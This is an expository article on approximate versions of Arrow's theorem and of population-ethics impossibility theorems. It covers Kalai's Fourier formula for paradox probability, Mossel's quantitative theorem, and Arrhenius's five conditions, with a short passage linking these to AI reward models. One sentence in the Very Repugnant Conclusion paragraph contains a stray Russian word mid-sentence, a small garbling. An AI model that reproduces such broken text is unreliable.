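# Approximate Versions of Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice and Population Ethics

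## What do the exact theorems say, and what do they leave open?

Social choice theory studies ways of combining several people's preferences into one collective preference, as an election does. Population ethics studies which of two possible populations is better when they differ in size and in how well their members live. Both fields have impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no method or theory can meet every condition on a short list, even though each condition seems like one that any sensible method or theory should meet. The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known one in the early 1950s. In population ethics, these results begin with the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has since proved versions with much weaker assumptions.

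Exact impossibility theorems distinguish only between satisfying a condition in every case and failing it. A voting rule that violates a condition in one contrived election out of trillions therefore counts as failing it, just like a rule that violates it every time. Researchers who work on approximate versions study how often a condition has to fail, and how badly.

### Arrow's theorem

Each voter in a finite group ranks at least three alternatives, such as candidates, policies or distributions of income, from best to worst. A profile lists every voter's ranking. A voting rule turns every profile into a collective preference between each pair of alternatives. This definition doesn't guarantee that the pairwise preferences form a ranking, and even under an ordinary rule they may not.

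The Marquis de Condorcet found the standard example in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives it with three voters and three alternatives:

- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

The group decides each pair by majority vote. Voters 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B. Voters 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C. But voters 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's are consistent. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other one.

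Arrow did not examine voting rules one at a time. He wrote down conditions and asked which rules meet them. In the form that Mossel (2018), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, uses, where voters' rankings contain no ties, a rule satisfies *transitivity* if, on every profile, whenever it puts a above b and b above c it also puts a above c. It satisfies *unanimity* if it puts a above b whenever every voter does. It satisfies *independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA) if the collective preference between two alternatives depends only on how voters rank those two. A *dictatorship* is a rule whose output always follows one voter's ranking, whatever the others want. (Mossel also counts a rule that always reverses one voter's ranking, but unanimity excludes that.)

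IIA is the least obvious of these. Compare Condorcet's profile with a second one from the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which voter 1 ranks B, A, C, voter 2 ranks C, A, B and voter 3 ranks B, C, A. Only B has moved, so voter 1 still prefers A to C and the other two still prefer C to A. IIA therefore requires the collective preference between A and C to be the same in both profiles. Majority rule satisfies this requirement because it uses only the votes on that pair. The Borda count, which gives an alternative three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third, violates it. On Condorcet's profile every alternative scores six, so A and C tie, but on the new profile moving B lowers A's score to five while C still scores six, so C ranks above A.

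Arrow's theorem is that with three or more alternatives, any voting rule that satisfies transitivity, unanimity and IIA is a dictatorship. Majority rule satisfies unanimity and IIA but violates transitivity, while the Borda count violates IIA. IIA causes much of the difficulty, because a rule that ranks each pair in isolation can't adjust its ranking of one pair to make it consistent with the others.

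The theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every logically possible profile. Arrow required this because people choose a rule before they know what the voters will want. When they do know something about those preferences in advance, the requirement can be too strong. For example, a rule for dividing a pie among selfish people doesn't need to handle the case in which somebody wants a smaller slice (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

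### Populations of different sizes

A population axiology is a ranking of possible populations from better to worse, based on who exists and how well they live. Welfare measures how good a life is for the person living it, and zero usually marks the point at which a life becomes worth living. Greaves's *Population axiology* begins with the two most obvious candidates, totalism, which ranks populations by their total welfare, and averagism, which ranks them by their average welfare. The two agree when the number of people is fixed but can rank populations differently when it varies.

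Totalism leads to what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. Ryberg (2019), in *Repugnant Conclusion*, quotes Parfit's original wording, which starts from at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life. For any such population, some much larger population would be better even though its members have lives barely worth living. Most people recoil from this. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows how hard it is to avoid. The short version in Bykvist (2024), in *Escaping the Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, needs only three populations, to which some made-up numbers can be attached:

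- A: 1 million people with welfare 100, who lead wonderful lives.
- A+: the same million people at 100, plus 99 million others with welfare 1.
- Z: 100 million people, all with welfare 2.

Going from A to A+ only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody, so by *Mere Addition*, A+ is at least as good as A. A+ and Z are the same size, but A+ has a total welfare of 199 million and an average of 1.99, while Z has a total of 200 million, an average of 2, and perfect equality. By *Non-Anti-Egalitarianism*, a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower total and average welfare. So Z is better than A+, and by transitivity Z is better than A. But *avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion* requires A to be better than Z.

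For any two of the three conditions, there is a theory that satisfies both and drops the third. Geometrism, which Theodore Sider devised as a counterexample rather than a serious proposal, ranks people from best off to worst off and shrinks each successive person's contribution by a constant factor. If the contributions shrink fast enough, even a large number of people with low welfare add almost nothing.

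| Theory | Ranking, best first | Condition it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Z, A+, A | Avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion |
| Averagism | A, Z, A+ | Mere Addition |
| Geometrism | A+, A, Z | Non-Anti-Egalitarianism |

One could object that the steps are too big, because A+ is grossly unequal and the move to Z takes a million people from wonderful lives to marginal ones. Bykvist replies that a longer chain of populations, with a smaller change at each step, reaches the same conclusion from weaker principles. Proofs of this kind set out a chain of outcomes in which the conditions imply that each outcome is better than the one before it (or at least as good), and that the first is better than the last. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, calls such a result a cyclic impossibility theorem.

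### A theorem that asks for less

A few philosophers respond to the paradox by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) therefore replaces the requirement to avoid that conclusion with a condition that is harder to give up, and proves that no population axiology satisfies all five conditions below. Their wording is close to that in Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*.

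- *Egalitarian Dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, it is the better one.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority.* A slight gain for one person cannot outweigh any loss whatever to others. For any welfare level there is some number n such that n excellent lives plus one life at that level are at least as good as n lives barely worth living plus one life slightly above that level, whoever else exists.
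- *Non-Elitism.* Take one person at a high level and enough people at some lower level. It is at least as good for all of them to be just slightly below the one person's level.
- *Weak Non-Sadism.* There is some number of lives at some negative level such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding those lives.
- *Weak Quality Addition.* There is some number of terrible lives such that, whatever population one starts from, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

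Thornley's version of the last condition is slightly stronger than Arrhenius's because the proof needs a single number of terrible lives that works for every starting population.

The proof derives a contradiction from a chain of comparisons. It starts with a vast population whose members are all at the two lowest positive welfare levels. Non-Elitism implies that this population is at least as good as one with some excellent lives and an enormous number of lives at the lowest positive level. Weak Non-Sadism implies that the second population is at least as good as one with the same excellent lives and a group of people with negative welfare. Repeated use of General Non-Extreme Priority shows that this third population is at least as good as one in which the people with negative welfare have risen to the third-lowest positive level and some of the excellent lives have dropped to it. Weak Quality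 Addition, with further use of General Non-Extreme Priority, then allows the remaining excellent lives to be replaced by a large number of lives at that same level. The first population is therefore at least as good as the last. But Arrhenius chooses the numbers so that the two populations are the same size, and everyone in the last is better off than everyone in the first, so Egalitarian Dominance implies that the last is better.

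A person can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject a population ranking that the theorem's Weak Quality Addition condition excludes, which Arrhenius calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The earlier population of a million people at welfare 100 has a total of 100 million. A второй population with a million people in torment at −100 and 201 million people at 1 has a total of 101 million, so totalism ranks it higher. With enough people at 1, it would do so however many people were in torment. Someone who gives extra weight to suffering might accept the Repugnant Conclusion but reject this worse one. The theorem also doesn't use Mere Addition, which many people are willing to drop on reflection.

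As Greaves notes, every impossibility theorem in the field so far includes a condition that rules out the Repugnant Conclusion or some close relative, and totalism satisfies all the other conditions. A convinced totalist can therefore still escape the theorems by rejecting that one condition. Arrhenius has made this response harder to accept but has not ruled it out.

Another, more technical way to avoid the contradiction is to reject the proof's assumption that a finite number of slight steps leads from a very good life down to a very bad one. Thornley describes a theory that does this, Lexical Totalism. It gives each life two scores, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy and one for lower goods such as mild pleasure, and it compares the second only when the first is equal. No number of slight steps leads from one category to the other, and the theory satisfies all five conditions.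 Thornley thinks this solution fails once we account for the risk in real choices. If the conditions concern slightly higher *chances* of a loss instead of slight losses, the contradiction returns without the assumption about small steps. Giving up transitivity does not avoid the contradiction either, because Arrhenius's chapter *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* proves the theorems without it.

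Arrow's theorem allows only individual rankings, which give no way to compare one person's gain with another's loss. The usual remedy is to allow such comparisons. Population theorems already allow them, so this remedy doesn't help. According to Arrhenius, the contradiction remains even with complete information about everyone's welfare.

That difference also matters for artificial intelligence. An AI objective is a function that scores outcomes for a system to pursue. A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's responses and is used to train it, and it is typically fitted to people's choices between pairs of responses. Both force competing preferences or values into a single ordering, which is why several papers apply ideas from social choice and population ethics to them. Eckersley argues that the population theorems apply to any objective that ranks outcomes completely,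 learned or not. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, treat training on human feedback as a form of voting. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles as the voters and study unanimity, which they call Pareto optimality. Arrow's theorem applies less directly than the population theorems. Eckersley observes that an AI system may be able to compare preferences that Arrow held to be incomparable, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) regards Arrow-style results as suggestive but not decisive here, partly because a language model has far more possible outputs than an election has candidates.

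### One bad case somewhere

A single cyclic profile is enough to show that a rule is not transitive, and Arrow's theorem guarantees only one. Mossel shows that this gives a weak lower bound on how often cycles occur. With three alternatives there are six possible rankings, so n voters can produce 6ⁿ profiles. If each voter picks a ranking independently and uniformly at random, every profile has probability 6⁻ⁿ. A rule that satisfies IIA and unanimity and is not a dictatorship therefore has a paradox probability, the chance of an intransitive outcome on a randomly drawn profile, of at least 6⁻ⁿ.

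With three voters the bound is 1 in 216, which is large enough to worry about, but it falls to about 1 in 60 million with ten voters and 1 in a 78-digit number with a hundred. For k alternatives, k factorial replaces the six, so the bound shrinks even faster when there are more than three. Mossel concedes that if the real probability were that small, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice.

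The bound is only a lower limit, and the actual probability can be higher. For majority rule with three voters, a profile is cyclic when each voter holds a different one of Condorcet's three rankings, or a different one of the three reversed rankings. Twelve of the 216 profiles are cyclic, so the paradox probability is 1 in 18. The exact theorem doesn't distinguish a rule that fails once in 18 elections from one that fails too rarely for anyone to see it happen in a lifetime. Mossel's own theorem gives a bound that does not shrink as the electorate grows, for rules that keep a fixed distance from dictatorship and leave every pairwise result reasonably open, but proving it took new mathematics.

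The gap in population ethics is harder to describe. A theory would still fail if it violated a condition only when comparing populations too large for the universe to hold. Calling such violations rare requires some way of counting them, because there is no electorate from which to draw comparisons at random and infinitely many populations are possible. Bykvist's measure of how close a theory comes to satisfying a condition is one attempt to provide this.

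### What "approximately" can mean

Saying that a rule approximately satisfies an axiom might mean that violations are rare, that the rule is close to one that satisfies the axiom exactly, or that each violation is mild. People easily confuse these claims, and the differences between them matter a lot.

For transitivity, the paradox probability measures how rare violations are. The distance between two rules measures how near they are, and it equals the probability that they give different outputs on a random profile. If a rule is within a distance of 1% of a transitive rule, it can produce cycles only on profiles where the two differ, so its paradox probability is at most 1%. Mossel states this as a remark because it follows immediately.

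The reverse does not follow so easily once the other axioms must also hold. A rule can rarely violate an axiom and still be far from every rule that satisfies them all. With three voters and three alternatives, majority rule breaks transitivity on only 1 profile in 18. But the only rules that satisfy transitivity, unanimity and IIA together are the three dictatorships, one for each voter, and majority rule is far from all of them. It departs from voter 1's ranking whenever voters 2 and 3 both disagree with voter 1 on some pair of alternatives. This happens for 19 of the 36 combinations of rankings those two voters can have, so majority rule's distance from each dictatorship is 19/36, or about 53%.

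A rule can also do very well on both and still fail about as badly as possible when it does fail. Suppose we use the Borda count with ten voters and three alternatives, breaking ties alphabetically, but reverse the output whenever all ten voters submit the same ranking. The ordinary Borda count satisfies unanimity, and the altered rule differs from the ordinary one on only 6 of the 6¹⁰ possible profiles, or about 1 in 10 million. On those 6 profiles, the output contradicts every voter on every pair of alternatives. Whether the altered rule counts as approximately respecting unanimity depends on what the rule is for.

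A theory can also violate a condition mildly but in every case. Bykvist argues that if a condition ranks one population above another, a theory that ties them is closer to the condition than one that reverses them, other things being equal. Bykvist also holds that a theory is closer if it violates the condition in a smaller proportion of cases, again other things being equal. Suppose there are a thousand comparisons, each between a small population of wonderful lives and a vast one of lives barely worth living. One theory ties every pair, and another ranks 999 of them as the condition requires and reverses the last. The second theory violates the condition less often but more severely, so other things are not equal, and neither principle settles which theory is closer.

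In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measure, one profile at a time, how mildly a voting rule violates IIA and unanimity. To score IIA, they delete each candidate in turn, rerun the rule and count the swaps of neighbouring candidates needed to turn the old order of the remaining candidates into the new one. A score of 1 means that no deletion changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means that every deletion completely reverses it. The unanimity score depends on the pair of candidates on which the fewest voters agree with the outcome. It is 0 only if the rule overrides a unanimous preference, and 1 if the outcome respects every majority.

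They applied both scores to a five-candidate Scottish council election, in Renfrewshire Ward 2 in 2022. The Borda count scored 0.93 for IIA and 1.00 for unanimity. Plurality, which counts only first choices, scored 0.80 and 0.44. Single transferable vote, which eliminates trailing candidates and transfers their votes, produced the same ranking as plurality and so also scored 0.44 for unanimity, but it scored only 0.73 for IIA. Under this rule, deleting a candidate changed the order of the others by an average of 27% of a complete reversal. No rule in the comparison overrode a unanimous preference in this election, so all of them would pass a pass/fail test of unanimity. But a score of 0.44 means that for some pair of candidates, only about 31% of voters agreed with the result.

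Sana and colleagues also restate Arrow's theorem in these terms. A rule is a dictatorship exactly when, on every profile, it scores 1 for IIA and more than 0 for unanimity. Their scores measure the size of a failure, but this restatement is no more informative than the original about how often failures must happen. A non-dictatorial rule would be consistent with it even if the only failure were an IIA score just below 1 on a single profile.

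## How often must a fair voting rule contradict itself?

Counting profiles showed that majority rule with three voters has a 1 in 18 probability of producing a paradox. Counting is impractical with a hundred voters, and a count for majority rule wouldn't cover any other rule. *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (Kalai, 2002) gives a formula for this probability that covers every rule satisfying IIA on three alternatives. For large classes of rules, the formula also leads to lower bounds that don't shrink as the electorate grows.

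### The formula

We again assume that voters pick their rankings of the alternatives a, b and c independently and uniformly at random. Real voters' opinions are correlated, but O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, defends the assumption as a basis for comparing rules when we have no other information.

Each ranking can be written as the answers to three questions: is a above b, is b above c, and is c above a? With +1 for yes and −1 for no, the ranking a, b, c becomes (+1, +1, −1). The third question is whether c is above a, rather than a above c, so that three identical answers form a cycle. The six rankings are therefore the six triples whose entries are not all equal.

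Let x be the list of all voters' answers to the first question, y the list for the second and z the list for the third. Under IIA the rule splits into three functions, f(x), g(y) and h(z), one for each question, and each takes the value +1 or −1. The outcome is cyclic exactly when all three values are equal.

For any three numbers p, q and r that are each +1 or −1, the expression ¼(1 + pq + qr + rp) equals 1 if they all agree and 0 if they don't. (When one differs from the other two, one product is +1 and two are −1.) Averaging over all profiles gives

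paradox probability = ¼ (1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)]),

where E stands for the average. Each average runs from −1, if the two collective answers always differ, to +1, if they always match. A rule therefore avoids cycles to the extent that its answers to different questions disagree.

A single voter's answers to any two of the questions differ more often than not. A voter gives the same answer to the first two questions only if their ranking is a, b, c or c, b, a. The product of those two answers is therefore +1 for two rankings and −1 for the other four, so its average is −1/3. The other two pairs of questions have the same average. Under a dictatorship, the collective answers are one voter's answers, so the three averages add up to −1 and the paradox probability is 0.

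### Rules as polynomials

For other rules we need a way to calculate the averages. Any function of n votes, each +1 or −1, has a unique expression as a polynomial in which no vote appears squared. For majority rule with three voters it is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three vote +1, this equals 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If one of them switches to −1, it equals 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. O'Donnell builds the polynomial for any rule by writing, for each pattern of votes, a product that equals 1 on that pattern and 0 on every other, multiplying it by the rule's output for that pattern, and adding the results.

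Mathematicians call this polynomial the Fourier expansion of the function. When the function's values are all +1 or −1, the squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so we can treat them as shares of a total. Let W₀ be the share on the constant term, W₁ the share on single votes, W₂ the share on products of two votes, and so on. A dictatorship has W₁ = 1. Majority rule with three voters has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4.

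The expansion makes E[f(x)g(y)] easy to calculate. Different voters are independent and each answer averages zero, so a product of votes from f and a product of votes from g cancel out on average unless they involve exactly the same voters. If they involve the same k voters, the average is (−1/3)ᵏ. When the rule uses one function f for all three questions, the formula becomes

paradox probability = ¼ + ¾W₀ − ¼W₁ + (1/12)W₂ − (1/36)W₃ + …

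For majority rule with three voters this is 1/4 − 3/16 − 1/144 = 1/18, which matches the count.

With very many voters, the majority's margins on two questions behave like a pair of normally distributed variables with correlation −1/3. A formula that Sheppard published in 1899 gives the probability that such a pair has opposite signs as arccos(−1/3)/π, or about 60.8%. The majority's answers therefore differ about 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a single voter's, and the probability of a paradox is about 8.8%. According to O'Donnell, Guilbaud first stated this result in 1952, and Garman and Kamien later proved it.

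The same method gives figures for other rules. The two-tier rule in the table takes a majority within each of many large, equal districts, then a majority of the districts. The average for this rule comes from Mossel (2020), *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*. Parity, which is not a realistic election rule, multiplies all the votes together.

| Rule for each pair | Weight on single votes (W₁) | Paradox probability |
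|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 | 0 |
| Majority, 3 voters | 0.75 | 5.6% |
| Majority, 5 voters | 0.70 | 6.9% |
| Majority, very many voters | 0.64 | 8.8% |
| Two-tier majority, very many voters | 0.41 | 14.6% |
| Parity, very many voters | 0 | 25% |

Three coin flips would also produce a cycle 25% of the time. Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, proved Kalai's conjecture that cycles are no more likely than this under rules that are monotone (extra support never hurts an alternative) and *balanced* (on each pair, each alternative wins on exactly half of the profiles). One rule that reaches 25% lets voter 1 decide between a and b, voter 2 between b and c, and voter 3 between c and a. For each pair, all the weight is on a single vote, but it belongs to a different voter each time, so every average in the formula is zero. To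 avoid cycles, a rule must put weight on the same voter for all three pairs.

### Kalai's theorem for balanced rules

A balanced rule has W₀ = 0. To keep the paradox probability low, it should put as much weight as possible on single votes, where each unit of weight lowers the probability by 1/4. The next best place is on products of three votes, where a unit lowers it by only 1/36. So when one function decides all three pairs,

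paradox probability ≥ (2/9)(1 − W₁).

If the paradox probability is exactly zero, W₁ must be 1, and f(x) is a sum a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The square of this sum always equals 1, but it contains a cross term 2aᵢaⱼxᵢxⱼ for each pair of voters, and these terms would make it vary unless every aᵢaⱼ were zero. So only one voter can have a nonzero coefficient, which must be +1 or −1, and the rule follows or reverses that voter. This proves Arrow's theorem for balanced rules. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem via Kalai's Fourier Analysis* contains a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

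Unlike the usual proofs, this one still works when the probability of a paradox is small but not zero. If that probability is ε, then W₁ is at least 1 − (9/2)ε. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that a function with all but a share δ of its weight on single votes agrees with one voter, or with the reverse of one voter, on all but at most a fraction δ/2 + O(δ²) of vote patterns.

Mossel's survey proves a version with cruder constants. All but δ of the weight of f is on the part that is linear in the votes, so the linear part is close to +1 or −1 on most vote patterns, and its square is close to 1. The sum of the cross terms in this square, Q, must then be close to zero on most patterns, and Q² exceeds 500δ on at most 1% of them. Q could still be enormous on the remaining patterns, but hypercontractivity excludes this for polynomials of low degree. It implies here that Q² is at least a twentieth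 of its average on more than 1% of patterns. The average of Q² is therefore at most 10,000δ. When δ is small enough, two voters cannot both have sizeable coefficients, so a single voter carries nearly all the weight.

Suppose that a balanced rule uses one function for all three pairs and produces cycles on 0.1% of profiles. At least 99.55% of its weight is on single votes. On each pair, it differs from one voter's preference, or from the reverse of that preference, on about 0.23% of vote patterns, so over all three pairs it differs on at most about 0.7% of profiles. These figures don't depend on the number of voters. Unanimity doesn't exclude the reversed case, since a rule can reverse voter 1's preferences on almost all profiles and still match the voters' preferences on the rare profiles where everyone agrees.

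Kalai's theorem also covers three different balanced functions. None of the three averages in the formula can then be below −1/3. If the paradox probability is ε, the averages add up to −1 + 4ε, so each must lie within 4ε of −1/3. An average that low requires f and g to put nearly all their weight on one voter's vote, the same voter for both. The constants are worse, but the distance from a dictatorship or a reversed one is still at most a fixed multiple of ε. Equivalently, a balanced rule at distance D from every dictatorship and reversed dictatorship must produce cycles with probability at least a constant times D, whereas the exact theorem guaranteed only 6⁻ⁿ.

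The theorem is most informative when the paradox probability is close to zero. At majority rule's 8.8%, the bound on W₁ is only about 0.61, and a rule with that much weight on single votes needn't be close to any dictatorship. So the theorem does not rule out a fair rule that does noticeably better than majority rule, with a paradox probability of, say, 3%.

### The best a fair rule can do

Kalai called a rule symmetric if no voter has a special position, meaning that for any two voters, some rearrangement of the electorate puts the first in the second's place without changing any output. This definition excludes dictatorships but includes majority rule and the two-tier rule with equal districts, even though the two-tier rule's output can depend on which voters share a district.

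Under a symmetric rule, each individual vote has the same coefficient, t. The sum of these coefficients, nt, equals the average of f(x) times (x₁ + … + xₙ). Since f(x) is always +1 or −1, this average is largest under majority rule, where f(x) always has the same sign as the sum of the votes. For large n the maximum is about √(2n/π), so W₁, which equals nt², can't exceed about 2/π, or 0.64. Putting this into the inequality for balanced rules gives a paradox probability of at least (2/9)(1 − 2/π), or 8.08%. The main result of *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* is the equivalent bound that the probability of a consistent outcome is at most 0.9192 as the number of voters tends to infinity.

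Keller restates this limit result as a minimum paradox probability of 0.0808 that holds for any number of voters if the rule is symmetric and treats all alternatives alike. This version can't be right for small electorates, because majority rule with three voters meets both conditions and has a paradox probability of only 0.056.

Majority rule gives a consistent outcome about 91.2% of the time in large electorates, slightly below the upper bound of 91.9%. The bound is higher because its derivation puts all the remaining weight on products of three votes, whereas majority rule also has some on products of five, seven and more. Kalai conjectured that no symmetric rule that treats the alternatives alike gives a consistent outcome more often than majority rule. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz proved this for large electorates with a theorem known as "Majority Is Stablest".

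Stability here means resistance to errors in recording votes. A voter's answers to the first two questions differ with probability 2/3, so reversing every answer in y gives a copy of x in which each vote has a 1/3 chance of being wrong. If a rule reverses its output when every voter switches sides, as majority rule does, then the more often it picks the same winner from x and the faulty copy, the lower its paradox probability. A dictatorship picks the same winner 66.7% of the time, majority rule 60.8%, and the two-tier rule 56.9%.

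The theorem replaces symmetry with a weaker condition on influence, the chance that changing one voter's preference on a pair changes the collective preference on that pair. A dictator has an influence of 1, while each of n voters under majority rule has an influence of about 0.8/√n, or 0.8% with 10,001 voters. For any margin of error, a balanced rule whose voters all have small enough influence has a paradox probability of at least 8.8%, the limit for majority rule, minus that margin. The original proof replaces the votes with normally distributed variables, which changes the averages very little when no voter has much influence. Borell had already shown that, for such variables, the most stable functions compare a weighted sum with a cutoff, as majority rule does.

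Mossel points out the irony that Condorcet's paradox counted against deciding pairs by majority, yet no other low-influence rule does noticeably better. However, the known proofs require a tiny cap on each voter's influence. For a margin of one percentage point, the cap is about 1 divided by a number with hundreds of digits, if the unspecified constant in the exponent is near 1. The theorem therefore suggests a general pattern but doesn't guarantee it for elections of realistic size.

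A later version allows some voters a lot of influence, as long as no small group can shift the average result much by fixing its votes in advance. Suppose voter 1 can reverse the majority's decision by voting −1. This voter's influence is 1, but nobody can predict the winner from voter 1's vote alone. The rule meets the weaker condition, and its paradox probability is about 30%.

### More alternatives and unbalanced rules

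Kalai's formula covers one set of three alternatives. A cycle among any three makes the whole outcome intransitive, so adding alternatives can't remove a cycle. But the formula doesn't give the chance of a consistent ranking of more than three alternatives, because cycles in different trios are not independent.

Under majority rule with many voters and k alternatives, the chance that some alternative beats all the others falls roughly like 1/k. Mossel's survey shows that the chance of a complete ranking is far smaller than 1/k!, the product 1/k × 1/(k − 1) × …, and that its logarithm falls in proportion to k to the power 5/3. Among low-influence rules that treat the alternatives alike, majority rule is close to the best at producing an alternative that beats all the others. For complete rankings of more than three alternatives, researchers know very little about which rule is best.

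Balance is a more serious restriction, since many real rules favour one option, for example by requiring two-thirds of the votes to change the status quo. If a rule is unbalanced, the constant terms of f, g and h enter the formula, and they can make the paradox probability small without any weight on single votes. Suppose f is always +1 and g is always −1, so b always comes last, and the voters choose between a and c by majority. This rule never produces a cycle and has no dictator, though it violates unanimity. Mossel reports several failed attempts, including Mossel's own, to extend the direct Fourier argument to unbalanced rules and to more alternatives.

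One could try to repair the theorem by adding rules of this kind to the dictatorships and claiming that a rule with few cycles must be near a rule on the longer list. Keller's 2009 paper shows that even then the distance can't be proportional to the paradox probability. In the counterexample, alternative a beats b only with an overwhelming majority, which happens with some tiny probability η. It beats c equally rarely, while b and c are treated equally. The rule is at least η away from every rule that never cycles. A cycle in which a beats b also requires b to beat c. But if nearly everyone ranks a above b, then b tends to be low in people's rankings and is very unlikely to beat c. The other possible cycle is unlikely for the same reason. With enough voters, the paradox probability is smaller than η by any chosen factor. Mossel, and later Keller in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's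 Impossibility Theorem* (2010), proved general theorems in which the paradox probability can be much smaller than the distance.

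## Must a rule that rarely contradicts itself be close to a dictatorship?

Kalai's theorem implies that a balanced rule on three alternatives must be close to a dictatorship if it rarely contradicts itself. Unbalanced rules can avoid cycles in other ways, such as by always ranking b last, so a general theorem needs a full list of the rules that satisfy both IIA and transitivity. *Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (Mossel 2009) gives this list for voters whose rankings contain no ties.

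### Rules that never produce a cycle

Under any rule on Mossel's list, the alternatives fall into blocks A₁, A₂, …, Aᵣ with these properties:

- On every profile, the rule ranks everything in A₁ above everything in A₂, everything in A₂ above everything in A₃, and so on.
- Within a block of three or more alternatives, the rule always follows one voter's ranking or always reverses it.
- Within a block of two, the rule can use any function of the voters' preferences between those two, as long as the function isn't constant.

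Every rule of this form satisfies IIA and transitivity, and no other rule does. With three alternatives, the rule can be a dictatorship or the reverse of one. It can also output the same ranking regardless of the votes, or fix one alternative at the top or bottom and let the voters decide between the other two. With four alternatives, it can always place a and b above c and d, choose between a and b by majority, and choose between c and d by a two-thirds vote.

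This last rule has no dictator and lets voters decide two of the six comparisons, but it settles the other four before anyone votes. It ranks a above c even if every voter prefers c to a. Mossel considers every rule on the list undesirable when there are at least three alternatives, because each either has a dictator over some of the alternatives or ranks some above others however people vote. A constitution might have good reasons to settle a comparison in advance, but it then ignores voters' preferences on that comparison.

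Any rule with more than one block violates unanimity. Arrow's theorem follows, since a rule that satisfies unanimity must have a single block and a dictator whose ranking it doesn't reverse. A much weaker condition, that for any two alternatives each beats the other on at least one profile, also leaves only one block, and the only possible rules for n voters are then the n dictatorships and their n reversals. Wilson had proved a similar result in 1972 for rankings that allow ties, but it doesn't fully determine the rule, because other voters may decide between two alternatives when the dictator is indifferent.

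The proof relies on pivotal voters. A voter is pivotal on a pair if, given the other votes, changing this voter's preference changes the collective one. Barberà showed that if voter 1 can be pivotal between a and b, and voter 2 can be pivotal between b and c, then an IIA rule produces a cycle on some profile. To construct the profile, let x, y and z again be the voters' answers to the three questions. Choose the other voters' answers in x so that voter 1 is pivotal on the first question, and the other voters' answers in y so that voter 2 is pivotal on the second. Then fill in z as follows:

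| Voter | Is a above b? | Is b above c? | Is c above a? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | free | y₁ | −y₁ |
| 2 | x₂ | free | −x₂ |
| Any other voter i | xᵢ | yᵢ | −xᵢ |

Each row contains two opposite answers, so it is a possible ranking however we fill the free cells. The last column determines the collective answer to the third question. Voter 1's free answer determines the collective answer to the first question, and voter 2's determines the answer to the second. We can choose these free answers so that all three collective answers match, which gives a cycle.

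If a rule never produces a cycle, any two comparisons that share an alternative and depend on the votes at all must therefore depend on the same single voter. With three alternatives, this leaves only the rules described above. Mossel obtains the blocks by adding alternatives one at a time.

### Mossel's theorem

Suppose that n voters choose independently and uniformly among all rankings of k alternatives, and that a rule satisfies IIA. Mossel's quantitative theorem is that if the paradox probability is below

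exp(−C/ε²¹),

then the rule is within a distance k²ε of some rule on the list. C is a positive constant that Mossel doesn't calculate. Neither C nor the rest of the bound depends on the number of voters.

The theorem also gives a minimum paradox probability for the rules people usually want. If a rule satisfies IIA, is more than k²ε away from every dictatorship and reversed dictatorship, and gives each alternative at least a k²ε chance of beating each other alternative, then its paradox probability is at least exp(−C/ε²¹), however many voters there are.

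The factor k² matters when there are many alternatives. With ten, ε must be 0.001 to conclude that the rule is within 10% of the list. For three alternatives, Mossel proves a version in which the distance is below ε. Mossel expected that the factor k² was unnecessary and that a fixed power of ε could replace the exponential.

### How the proof works

A voter's influence on a pair of alternatives is the probability that changing their vote on that pair would change how the rule ranks it. For three alternatives, Mossel chooses a small cutoff η and groups IIA rules by which voters have influence above η, and on which pairs.

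Suppose voter 1's influence on the choice between a and b is above η, and so is voter 2's influence on the choice between b and c. The exact version of Barberà's construction guarantees only one profile with a cycle. To show that cycles are reasonably common, Mossel needs both voters to be pivotal on the same profile reasonably often. This isn't automatic, because two events that each happen 1% of the time may never happen together.

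An inequality called inverse hypercontractivity provides the missing step. Whether voter 1 is pivotal depends only on how people compare a with b, and whether voter 2 is pivotal depends only on how they compare b with c. Each voter's two comparisons have a correlation of −1/3, so knowing one leaves a lot of randomness in the other. The inequality implies that if an event about the first set of comparisons and an event about the second each have probability at least η, they happen together with probability at least η³. The bound would be η² if the comparisons were independent, and there would be no positive lower bound if they were perfectly correlated, because the two events could then exclude each other.

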